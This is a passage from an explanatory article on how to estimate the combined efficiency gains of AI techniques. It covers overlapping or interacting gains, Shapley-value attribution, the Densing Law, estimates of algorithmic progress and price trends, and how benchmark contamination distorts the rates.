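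Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* when they tried to find which parts of a language model matter. They borrow an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would have killed him. Stopping only one soldier would not have saved the prisoner, so each soldier looks innocent until someone considers stopping both.

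The pattern reverses when techniques help each other. In the earlier invented example of 4-bit weights and a smaller cache, multiplying the separate gains of 2.5x and 1.21x gave 3.03x, but the joint gain was 4.44x. Removing the techniques one at a time would give gains of 3.67x for the weights and 1.78x for the cache, which multiply to 6.5x.

With two techniques, the results always satisfy an exact rule:

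product when added × product when removed = (joint gain)²

With two techniques, the two products multiply to the square of the joint gain, so the joint gain always lies between them. For A and B, 5 × 2.45 = 12.25, which is 3.5 squared. The rule can fail with three or more techniques, but a large difference between the products still shows that the techniques interact.

A forecaster who finds a published gain should therefore check whether the researchers added the technique to an older system or removed it from a newer one. Multiplying gains from removal tests can underestimate the combined gain, which is easy to miss if the forecaster expects only overestimates.

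### Four changes to a small Transformer

Gundlach's team ran removal tests for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, retuned the learning rate, and compared the training compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose 5.3 because it was the lowest loss every version could reach. Models at that loss are very weak, typically giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200.

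| Modern component | Older version | Gain in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a function applied to intermediate results | GeLU | 1.17x |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| Normalization (rescaling of intermediate results) before attention | Normalization after attention | 1.87x |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09x |
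| Cosine schedule for lowering the learning rate | Inverse-square-root schedule | under 1.05x |

The paper counts the two kinds of normalization change as one, which makes four changes, all from after the original 2017 Transformer. Their gains multiply to 3.55x. But when the team built a "Retro" Transformer with all four changes reversed, the modern version was only 1.33x as efficient as the Retro one.

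They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM. Multiplying the four gains by the gain from switching from an LSTM to the Retro Transformer gave a predicted joint gain of 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x. In both comparisons, multiplication overstated the gain by a factor of about 2.7.

The joint gains of 1.33x and 7.9x come from lines that the team fitted to results from models of many sizes. In a footnote to the paper, the team also gives joint gains of 2.7x and 5.9x, based on individual training curves. The gains in the table appear to come from individual curves too, since the team had no fitted lines for most of those components. It is therefore fairer to compare 3.55x with 2.7x, which is an exaggeration of only 1.3x.

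The LSTM result adds little further evidence. The predicted 21.7x is 3.55x multiplied by about 6.1x for the switch from an LSTM to the Retro Transformer. The fitted lines give almost the same gain for that switch (7.9 / 1.33 ≈ 5.9), so nearly all the shortfall comes from the same four components. With individual curves, the switch gives a gain of 5.9 / 2.7, or 2.2x. The prediction would then be 3.55 × 2.2, or 7.8x, which again overstates the measured gain of 5.9x by a factor of 1.3.

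The tests support the claim that multiplying these gains overstates their combined effect, but the size of the error is still uncertain. They don't justify using 2.7 as a standard correction for overlap.

#### An old engine in a modern car

Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparing a model to a car. A Model T engine might perform much worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the other parts would not suit it. Anyone who used this test to measure progress in engines would overestimate it, and the same would happen with gearboxes or brakes. Likewise, an older component may do more harm in a modern Transformer than it did alongside the components of its own time.

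The four Transformer components looked more valuable in removal tests than they were together, which suggests that they depend on each other. By contrast, techniques that save the same thing, such as A and B, look less valuable in those tests.

In another invented case, two components each give a 1.1x gain when added alone to an old model, and 1.8x when added together. Removing either one from the new model, which has both, makes it look worth 1.8 / 1.1, or about 1.64x, and the two removal gains multiply to about 2.7x. The pair is therefore super-multiplicative when measured from the old model (1.8x is more than 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21x) but sub-multiplicative when measured from the new one (1.8x is less than 2.7x).

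Gundlach's team describes its four changes as sub-multiplicative, which is correct for gains measured by removing changes from the modern model. The team did not report the gains from adding the changes one at a time to the Retro Transformer, and those gains might have multiplied to less than the joint gain. The paper is therefore weak evidence that the gains from techniques tested alone on an old system always multiply to more than their joint gain.

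The team also found that papers introducing an improvement reported significantly larger gains than either later papers comparing several methods or the team's own tests. Estimates for rotary encoding range from 10–30% in one earlier study to 70% in another, and the team's estimate was 44%.

### Newer recipes and newer data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested only two factors together. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models with combinations of recipe and text, and compared the compute needed to reach the same average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

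At Patel and Han's largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, the newer recipes alone gave a 3.7x efficiency gain (1.24x a year) and the newer data alone gave 12x (1.51x a year). Multiplying these gives 44x, or 1.87x a year. But when Patel and Han switched both the recipe and the data from 2019 to 2025 versions, the gain was about 15x over the six years, or 1.57x a year, so multiplying the separate gains overstated the total by a factor of about three.

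Patel and Han still describe the two gains as mostly independent. They fitted a formula in which each recipe and each data set adds its own fixed number of points, and it explained 88% of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations.

That result is consistent with the overlap in compute. Suppose, for illustration, that an old method needs 4 times as much compute to gain 2 points and 8 times as much to gain 4 points. Two improvements that each add 2 points are then worth 4x each. If their points add up perfectly, together they are worth 8x, half the 16x that multiplying them would give. The joint gain also depends heavily on one of the 49 combinations, the newest recipe with the newest data, and a formula fitted to the whole grid could be inaccurate for that combination.

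Scale may also explain part of the shortfall. Better data cuts the budget by a factor of 12, and the newer recipe's gain may be less than 3.7x on that smaller budget. Patel and Han trained only one model for each of the 49 combinations, and the benchmarks were noisy, so their results don't show which explanation matters most.

### What training tests miss about inference

Both studies counted arithmetic during training, not how efficiently a finished model runs. Some of the most useful techniques for running models don't reduce that arithmetic. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives the example of FlashAttention, which does the same attention calculation while moving less data. The paper puts its compute-equivalent gain at 1x, although it makes training 2 to 4 times as fast. Patel and Han likewise note that sharing attention keys, which shrinks the KV cache, doesn't count as a gain in their study.

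The Transformer tests also used 128-token sequences, which are too short for KV cache size to matter much. Gundlach's team did not test quantization, distillation, speculative decoding or reasoning, so its 1.33x is not evidence about whether, for example, quantization and speculative decoding overlap on a phone.

The interactions also have different causes. In training, they come mostly from how well the components learn together. When a finished model runs, many of them come from the chip and its software, and a different chip can change them. Waseem and Hassan give a formula for the share of running time that a technique saves:

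share of time saved = σ × (1 − 1/s)

Here σ is the affected stage's share of the running time, and s is how many times faster that stage becomes. An earlier technique can change either number. For example, pruning image tokens shortens the stage that reads the prompt, which lowers σ. It also shrinks that stage's matrices, which can change s for any quantization applied afterwards.

Waseem and Hassan found that pruning and compilation, which merges a model's small operations into fewer steps, changed how much later techniques helped. Relying on savings measured separately could therefore change the conclusion about whether a model responds fast enough for its robot. Some techniques could even change from helpful to harmful. For example, storing one model's weights in 8 bits made it faster on an A10G, a chip common in cloud services, but slower on an H100.

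These were robot models, which often process a long prompt and then produce only a few actions, so the measured gains don't apply to chatbots. The procedure can be reused, but a forecaster interested in laptops needs to run the joint test on a laptop, with the intended model and context length.

### When the parts add up to too little

Gundlach and colleagues also found the opposite error, where the listed parts multiply to far less than the total. They multiplied the measured 7.9x by estimates from other papers for mixtures of experts (2x), better data (3x) and better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens (1.6x), which gave about 76x. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had estimated 22,000x for 2012 to 2023, about 290 times as large, from the published results of past models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

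Double counting cannot explain this gap. Nobody tested whether the three estimates from other papers overlap with the 7.9x or with each other, but any overlap would bring the total below 76x and widen the gap.

Gundlach's team attributes most of the gap to gains that grow with scale. A loss of 5.3 takes a Transformer only about 10¹⁵ operations of training, while the team puts the training budgets of 2023 at 1.3 × 10²² operations. To reconstruct the gain at that scale, the team multiplied three factors:

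| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352x |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7x |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6x |
| All three | about 3,360x |

The team got the 352x by extending its fitted lines for Transformers and LSTMs about five orders of magnitude beyond its largest experiments, which used around 10¹⁷ operations. The 3.7x comes from published formulas for how loss depends on model size and data, not from new experiments.

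A small change in the slopes of those lines makes a large difference to the estimate. Changing them by 25% gives the range of 485x to 35,860x mentioned earlier, a factor of 74, when the lines pivot at 10¹⁶ operations, where the team has measurements. If they pivot at a single operation instead, the same change gives a range of 17x to 2.16 million x. The wider range is less realistic because pivoting there also changes the predicted losses at scales the team has measured.

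The reconstruction is still 6.5x short of the 22,000x estimate. Data selection and tokenizers could account for much of that gap, since the team's own estimates for them multiply to 4.8x. But the range runs from 485x to 35,860x, so the near agreement between the two totals is weak evidence that the list of parts is right.

The product of the gains on a forecaster's list can be too high because the gains overlap, or too low because the tests were too small or the list was incomplete. These errors can cancel, so a product that matches the observed progress does not prove that the list is complete and free of double counting.

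### Dividing a joint gain

One way to divide a measured joint gain among the techniques is to add them one at a time and credit each with the improvement it makes when added. These credits always multiply to the joint gain.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists ten successive records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. The time fell from 45 minutes to 7.8, a total gain of 5.8x. Muon, a new method of updating the weights, cut it from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a gain of 1.26x. The last improvement, storing intermediate results in a 16-bit format, cut it from 8.2 to 7.8 minutes, a gain of 1.05x. The nine gains multiply to exactly the total because each is measured from the previous record.

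However, the credit each improvement gets depends on when it arrived. The 16-bit format might have saved a larger or smaller share of the time if it had come before Muon. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same weakness in bank forecasts, where analysts explain the difference between two results by changing one input at a time. The steps always add up to the whole difference, but their order can greatly affect how much of it each input explains.

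The invented techniques A and B have two possible orders. If A comes first, it earns 2.5x and B earns 1.4x. If B comes first, it earns 2x and A earns 1.75x. Averaging over all possible orders removes the dependence on any one of them, and the result is the Shapley value. *Why did the distribution change?* traces it to a 1953 paper by Shapley in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Because the gains multiply, the forecaster should average their logarithms:

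credit for A = exp[(ln 2.5 + ln 1.75) / 2] = 2.09x

credit for B = exp[(ln 2 + ln 1.4) / 2] = 1.67x

| Order (invented case) | Credit for A | Credit for B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2.5x | 1.4x | 3.5x |
| B, then A | 1.75x | 2x | 3.5x |
| Shapley value | 2.09x | 1.67x | 3.5x |

Averaging the factors themselves would give 2.125x and 1.7x, which multiply to 3.6x instead of 3.5x.

A shortcut for two techniques is to divide both separate gains by the square root of the exaggeration. Here the exaggeration is 5 / 3.5, or 1.43, and its square root is 1.195. Dividing 2.5 and 2 by 1.195 gives 2.09 and 1.67 again. For Patel and Han's results, the shortcut turns 12x for data and 3.7x for recipes into about 7.0x and 2.1x, which multiply to roughly the measured 15x. This assumes that both separate gains use the 2019 baseline.

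*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) explains that the Shapley value is appealing because it is the only division that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. For instance, the credits must add up to the whole joint result, and a technique that never helps must get no credit. Moehle and colleagues recommend the Shapley value for similar reasons.

#### More than two techniques

The exact calculation requires testing every combination, which means 64 tests for six techniques. An alternative that needs fewer tests is to average the gain from adding each technique alone with the gain lost by removing it from the full set. *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls this average the Archipelago value. It equals the Shapley value for two techniques but can differ from it for three or more.

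Suppose three techniques all remove the same waste, so any one of them gives a 2x gain and adding the others does nothing. Removing one technique from the full set then changes nothing, which counts as a 1x gain. Averaging the logarithms of the 2x and 1x gains credits each technique with 1.41x, but the three credits multiply to 2.8x, more than the true joint gain of 2x. The Shapley value credits each technique with 1.26x, and those three credits multiply to 2x.

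Moehle and colleagues suggest estimating the Shapley value from a random sample of orders when there are too many combinations to test. A forecaster can also treat closely linked techniques as one, as with distilled reasoning. Grouping six techniques into three cuts the number of combinations to test from 64 to 8.

### What the credits cannot predict

The joint gain of A and B is 3.5x however the forecaster divides it, so dividing it doesn't improve an estimate of the net rate. The credits also don't predict what either technique will add to a particular system. In the tests, adding B gives a gain of 1.4x to a system that already uses A and 2x to a system that uses neither. B's Shapley credit of 1.67x averages these two gains, so a company can predict its own gain better from the test result that matches its system.

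Some of the orders in the average may also be impossible. A developer can't distil a reasoning model that nobody has trained yet, but the ordinary Shapley value still includes the order in which distillation comes first. Moehle and colleagues mention a version that excludes impossible combinations, and it can divide the credit differently.

The credits also don't show whether a gain will happen again. If A is the change from 16-bit to 4-bit weights, its 2.09x is a one-off gain. A new technique C could overlap with A, B or neither, and the credits for A and B don't show which. Measuring how much C adds would require another round of tests that includes it.

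Shares of past progress are just as hard to apply to future progress, because they depend on scale and on how they were estimated. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer gave a 7.2x gain (95% interval 3.3x to 45.7x), which is about 20% of their 22,000x total on a log scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of their 3,360x total, also on a log scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. We can't tell from either percentage how much the next change of architecture will save for a model small enough to run on a phone.

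## Estimate the net rate from observed outcomes

A forecaster can avoid multiplying the gains from separate techniques by finding the smallest or cheapest model that had reached a fixed capability by each date, then measuring how fast that minimum size or cost falls. This rate needs no correction for overlap because each model's size and cost already reflect the combined effect of its techniques. For example, when a developer combines distillation with a mixture of experts, any saving that the two techniques share appears only once in the finished model's size.

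To do this, the forecaster lists every model that reaches the capability, keeps the ones that needed less than all earlier models, and fits a straight line to the logarithms:

ln(least resource) = a − g × t

Here t is time in years, and the net rate is e^g. The table below uses invented data and lists the record-setting models for a fixed test score.

| Month (invented case) | Parameters | Bits per weight | Memory for weights |
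|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 billion | 8 | 40 GB |
| 8 | 22 billion | 8 | 22 GB |
| 14 | 14 billion | 8 | 14 GB |
| 24 | 14 billion | 4 | 7 GB |

The best-fit line through the memory column falls by 2.4x a year, which means memory halves every 9.5 months. The line through the parameter column falls by only 1.7x a year, because the last record came entirely from storing each weight in fewer bits. Both numbers are shrink rates, which are net rates where the resource is model size. Multiplying the 2.4x by a gain from 4-bit storage would count that gain twice.

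### The Densing Law

In practice, few models land on exactly the same score, so there are rarely enough of them for a good line. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, get around this by converting each model's score into a size. They define

capability density = effective parameters / actual parameters

where the effective parameters are the number that a reference model would need for the same score. If a model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 3.

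The team trained its own reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on the text used for MiniCPM-3-4B, a small model for personal devices. Each one saw 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. From these runs the team fitted a curve for the loss on the answers to test questions:

loss = a × N^−α + b × D^−β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. Most of these models scored no better than random guessing, so the team used larger, well-trained MiniCPM-3 models to fit an S-shaped curve relating loss to test scores. Inverting both curves converts a score into a loss, and then into the number of parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to get that score.

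Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open base models, which have not been tuned to follow instructions. The scores came from five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3 in 2024. The logarithm of the highest density rose by 0.0073 a day, so the highest density doubled every 95 days, or grew 14x a year. The paper's headline figure is a doubling time of 3.3 months, or 12x a year, because it uses a slope rounded to 0.007.

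A later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and finds a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. The doubling time is close to the earlier version's, but the annual rate differs more, at about 11x.

#### How solid is the conversion?

Gemma-2-9B's density of 3 implies an effective size of about 27 billion parameters, 33 times the size of the largest model used to fit the loss curve. The conversion also gets less stable as models improve:

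effective parameters = [(loss − b × D₀^−β) / a]^(−1/α)

D₀ is the assumed 1 trillion tokens, and b × D₀^−β is the loss that would remain however large the reference model became. As an invented example, suppose this floor is 0.40 and α is 0.3. Cutting the loss from 0.50 to 0.49 then raises the effective size by 42%, but cutting it from 0.44 to 0.43 raises it by 161%. A few leaked test questions could therefore raise a strong model's measured density a lot.

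The law also tracks the highest density at each date, whatever the model's size, rather than a single capability level. The trend therefore shows how quickly models can shrink at a fixed capability only if well-trained models of different sizes have the same density. Tsinghua University calls this the team's core hypothesis. It may be roughly true, but Llama-3.1-405B was among the best open models of its time and did not have the highest density. Xiao's team suggests that developers can't afford to train such large models as thoroughly. If so, the trend among small models could overstate how quickly the largest ones can shrink.

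The rate also changed over time. On MMLU, the knowledge benchmark, the slope was about 0.0048 a day before the release of ChatGPT and 0.0073 after it. The paper describes this as 50% faster growth. The yearly factor rose from 5.8x to 14x, so a forecast depends heavily on the starting date chosen.

#### What the density leaves out

Density is based on parameter count, so the memory saved by quantizing a model to 4 bits does not raise its density. If quantization lowers the model's score, its density falls.

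The team also left out instruction-tuned models, partly because the tuning data can resemble the test questions. It let models write out steps on some benchmarks but excluded models that gain capability by thinking at length. For those models, it suggests using the amount of computation done at run time instead of the parameter count. That change would be sensible but would produce a different rate.

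Density also leaves out training compute. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in density to more and better training data. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The effect of longer training belongs in a shrink rate, but the developer has to use more compute to get it.

#### Most of the compressed models were less dense

The paper compares five pruned or distilled models with their originals, and only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. Two small Llama-3.2 models and the 4-billion-parameter Minitron came from pruning and distilling Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-2-9B and another small Gemma-2 model came from distilling Gemma-2-27B.

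In a hypothetical example, an 8-billion-parameter model has a density of 2, which gives it 16 billion effective parameters. Someone compresses it to 4 billion parameters, and its density falls to 1.5, leaving 6 billion effective parameters. A model with the original density would need only 3 billion parameters to match that. The compressed file is half the size, but it would be wrong to count this as a 2x gain in a shrink rate at fixed capability.

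The team suspects that the compressed models didn't get enough training. Five models from two families are thin evidence. They were also compared with their larger originals, not with ordinary models of the same small size, so distillation could still be the best way to make a 1-billion-parameter model. The distilled Gemma-2-9B is one of the two models that the paper names as reaching a density of 3, so the trend already includes at least some of the gain from distillation.

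#### Facts may not shrink

The benchmarks in the Densing Law mix skills with knowledge, and the model size needed for each may shrink at very different speeds. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out from other facts. For example, if an organisation could have been founded in any year from 1500 to 2025, its founding year takes about 9 bits to store, and better training can't reduce that by much.

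The paper argues that the number of obscure facts a model knows depends on its parameter count. On this test, open models of a given size have apparently not improved over time. This is consistent with rising density on mathematics or programming, but a forecaster interested in an assistant that recalls obscure facts offline should not use 11x a year as the rate at which parameter count shrinks, because the right rate could be close to 1x.

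### Pretraining compute from 2012 to 2023

Other researchers track training compute instead of model size. They study catch-up progress, the fall over time in the resources needed to reach a capability that an earlier model had.

The estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and their team in *Algorithmic progress in language models* is now mostly useful as history. It covers about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and leaves out everything done after pretraining, including reasoning. The team assumed that better algorithms work as if a model had more parameters and more data, and that both effects grow exponentially:

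loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−p × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−q × t)

The ratio p/α is the yearly growth, in natural logarithms, of the effective number of parameters, and q/β is the same for data. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so adding the two ratios gives the growth in effective compute. The estimated growth was 2.7x a year, which means the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months.

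The original 95% interval was a doubling time of about 5 to 14 months, or 1.8x to 5.3x a year. Epoch AI later used updated data to widen the interval to 1.5x to 64x a year. The central estimate stayed the same, but a forecaster who uses the old interval is far too confident.

#### Laboratories choose their budgets

The formula may have a deeper problem, because it assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and that a laboratory's algorithms can affect how much data or compute it uses.

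If the laboratories with the best algorithms also collect the largest data sets, their models do well for both reasons, but the formula attributes the whole gain to data. This makes β too large and the estimate of algorithmic progress, q/β, too small. The bias can also run the other way. A laboratory with weak algorithms may need far more data to keep up with a rival that has good ones. β is then too small, and the estimate of progress is too large.

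Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and data sizes from Ho's study. With true progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and data size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact estimates seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ.

Some evidence suggests that the real bias is upward. In experiments that hold the algorithms fixed, β is about 0.37, while Ho's team estimated about 0.04. Taken at face value, that difference would overstate the logarithmic rate of progress about ninefold. If that held for the whole estimate, 2.7x a year would become 1.1x, and the halving time would go from 8.4 months to more than six years.

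Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument. His derivation covers only the data half of the formula. The two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho's team attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its data set. The ninefold correction is probably too uncertain to apply, but it's a good reason to suspect that any interval from such a formula is too narrow.

### The same question with newer models

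*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly avoids this bias. It uses 1,324 test scores to put 179 models on a single scale of capability, C, and relates that scale to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k measures how much capability improves with more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe, so they wouldn't mistake the effect of better algorithms for an effect of compute. They then tracked how fast b rose among the most capable models. Each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^((yearly rise in b) / k).

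Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each.

| Family used for the slope | k | Yearly rise in b | Fall in training compute a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x (2–10x) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x (1–10x) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x (7–50x) |

The average slope gives about 6x a year. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Because k is in an exponent, small changes in it change the estimate a lot. If b rises by 0.3 a year, the estimate is 4.5x a year when k is 0.20 and 12x when k is 0.12.

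They also tried to exclude distilled models, whose training compute doesn't include the teacher's. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. But developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, so their estimate probably still includes some of this gain.

#### 16x to 60x a year

The simplest method gives the highest numbers. Aaron Scher uses it in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper takes scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. For each score, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median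 rate from these lines is 16x a year, and a weighted average, with weights Scher chose himself, is about 60x. His overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

Scher included distilled models, which seems right for measuring catch-up progress, because a company that wants to match last year's best model will learn from whatever other models it can.

The lines behind these averages vary enormously. At an index score of 50, compute fell by 2.1x a year, and at 45 it fell by about 30,000x. No line had more than eight models, and several had only two. One critic argued that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 caused most of the fast progress. Both are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training. When an efficient model later reaches the same score, the drop partly reflects the earlier model's inefficiency. The critic suggested keeping separate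 rates for catching up with such models and with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic accepted that they weren't the main cause but still thought this was a significant change from two data points. Scher conceded a related weakness, that many commercial models have no public compute estimate. For example, OpenAI's o1 might have reached Grok 3's score first and with less compute, and including it would have made that line less steep.

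The critic blamed the wrong thing, but the weighted average is still fragile. Leaving out the single line at a score of 45 cuts it from 57x to 25x, while the median hardly changes. The 16x is clearly the better estimate to use, because the 60x mostly reflects that one unusual line.

Even 16x may be too high for some purposes. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort, and training compute doesn't include the extra tokens a model writes at that setting. He compares two of Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5-72B and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about 7.5 months later and scored higher. Total parameters fell by a factor of 2.4, active parameters by about 24 and training compute by roughly 10. But the newer model cost more to run on the tests because it wrote far more tokens at a similar price per token.

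Epoch AI's estimate of catch-up progress in training falls between these, at around 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Its author acknowledges that the estimate could easily change.

### Price per token and price per task

Prices avoid some of these problems because they are public and reflect techniques that help only when a model runs. They also reflect hardware costs and profit margins, so a forecaster has to separate those out before calling the result a software gain.

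*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a price index depends heavily on how it accounts for quality. One common kind of index tracks each model's own price from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, such an index fell by only about 7% a year, because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model by much. But it missed the improvement from new models, which kept arriving at similar prices with better benchmark scores. To include that improvement, Zhu estimated each model's capability from benchmark scores, fitted the relationship between capability and list price, and tracked the price of a constant level of capability.

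The price per token in Zhu's index fell by 0.51 a year in natural logarithms (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), which is a net rate of about 1.7x a year (1.1x to 2.4x). This is much slower than the 5x to 10x that Gundlach and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress*. One reason is that Zhu's index covers the whole market, while their estimate follows the best-value models. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because Zhu reports that the prices of even the cheapest offers in the new data fell more slowly than earlier studies found.

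The fall was also uneven. Half of it happened in two months, February and September 2025, and the index didn't fall at all between January and July 2026. A line fitted in late 2025 would have given a faster rate than one fitted in mid-2026.

Zhu found no clear fall in the price per completed task, since all the intervals include zero. This isn't evidence that the cost per task has stopped falling, because the token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months. The index therefore can't show whether models used more or fewer tokens in 2025. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's estimate that cost per task has fallen by about 13x a year since 2023, and Zhu says the index can't test that figure. For now, a forecast of cost per task has to allow for anything from almost no decline to a very fast one.

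### What each rate already contains

None of these studies separates the six techniques, but what each one counts shows which gains are already inside it.

| Estimate | Resource | Fall a year | Quantization | Distillation | Sparsity | Redesigned attention | Speculative decoding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Parameters of base models | 12–14x | No | Yes | Mainly pruning | Effect on scores only | No | No |
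| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining compute | 2.7x | No | Unclear | Unclear | Effect on loss only | No | No |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute | 6x | No | Removed where known | Yes | Effect on training only | No | Partly |
| MIRI | Training compute | 16–60x | No | Yes | Yes | Effect on training only | No | Yes, but not the extra tokens |
| Zhu, per token | List price | 1.7x | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not the extra tokens |
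| Zhu, per task | List price | No clear fall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the extra tokens |

"Yes" in the price rows assumes that companies pass at least some of their savings on to customers.

A forecaster who uses the Densing Law to estimate memory in bytes can add the gain from quantization once, if the starting model uses 16-bit weights and the future one will use 4-bit weights. That gain should be less than 4x to allow for lost quality. Savings from smaller KV caches can also be added, as gigabytes saved on top of the savings from the weights. The trend already includes distillation, better data, longer training and pruning, so adding them would count them twice.

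Gains from reasoning are harder to account for. The Densing Law excludes reasoning, so in principle we could count its gain separately, along with the extra tokens it uses. But the training data of newer base models may include worked solutions, so a newer density trend could already contain part of that gain.

Multiplying a training-compute estimate by the Densing Law would count some gains twice, because better data and better architectures reduce both training compute and model size. The estimates can instead serve as checks on each other, using the rough rule that parameters grow with the square root of training compute. Under that rule, falls of 2.7x, 6x and 16x in compute correspond to falls of about 1.6x, 2.4x and 4x in parameters, all far below the Densing Law's 12x to 14x. Longer training could explain part of the gap, because it makes models smaller without saving compute, but a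 gap this large is also a reason to be cautious about the Densing Law.

A price trend needs no separate gains added to it, because each of the six techniques can lower a provider's costs. It needs adjusting only for the number of tokens per task, and only if the price is per token.

Some outcome series can't give a net rate. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that runs on a MacBook Pro, including models with 4-bit weights. The best score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months, which the article describes as a doubling every 10.7 months. This is useful evidence that the techniques together have improved what a real device can do, but a doubled score doesn't mean that a model needs half the resources to do the same work. The doubling time also depends on where the index sets its zero point. If the index added 10 points to every score, the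 same models would have gone from 20 to 57, a doubling every 16 months.

### Where a single line can mislead

Leaked test questions are a problem for all these estimates, because even those that use prices also rely on test scores. If newer models have seen more of the questions during training than older models did, their scores overstate their capability, and the resources needed for a given capability seem to fall faster than they do.

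Zhu tried to measure how much leaked benchmark questions distort the estimated fall in price. One test could check nine of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. Six of the nine behaved differently for models released at different times, as they would if the questions had leaked. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it lowered the estimated yearly fall in price by 0.40 to 0.51, in natural logarithms, under two of the three statistical methods. A reduction of 0.40 turns a 2x yearly fall into 1.3x. Under the third method, the effect was smaller and could have been zero.

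Removing suspect tests can change the estimated rate of progress a lot without changing how the models rank. Suppose three models have estimated capabilities of 1, 2 and 4 with the suspect tests, and 1, 1.5 and 2 without them. The order is the same, but the total improvement is only a third as large. Checking that a benchmark ranks models sensibly is therefore not enough to justify using it to estimate a rate.

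The choice of record-setting models affects the rate just as much. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that treating this as a trend gives an improvement of 5¹², or 244 million times, a year. That figure is implausible, but a smaller error of the same kind is easy to miss in a trend line with four or five points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds a rate of 6x when it follows the most capable models, but 9x when it follows the models with the best algorithms in the same data.

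A fitted trend can also include one-off gains. In the invented table at the start, memory falls by 2.4x a year, but the last halving came from a change of number format that can't be repeated. The Densing Law may include similar gains. Llama's training data grew almost 11-fold between its first and third generations. Another step of that size would need about 160 trillion tokens, and the Tsinghua University team itself says that the supply of public data can barely keep up. Better data or synthetic text might fill the gap, so the trend won't necessarily slow down, but the fitted line can't show whether it will.

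A forecaster can at least note the number format, training tokens, teacher model and tokens per answer for every model on the trend line. If the last few record-setting models all owed their gains to the same change, extending the line at its full slope would be rash.

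## Join the net rate to hardware and price trends

The cost of running a model depends on chips as well as on the model itself, and chips get cheaper too. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) observes that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply. That works when the software gain is a fall in the operations a task needs and the hardware gain is a fall in the price of the same operation:

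cost per task = operations per task × price per operation

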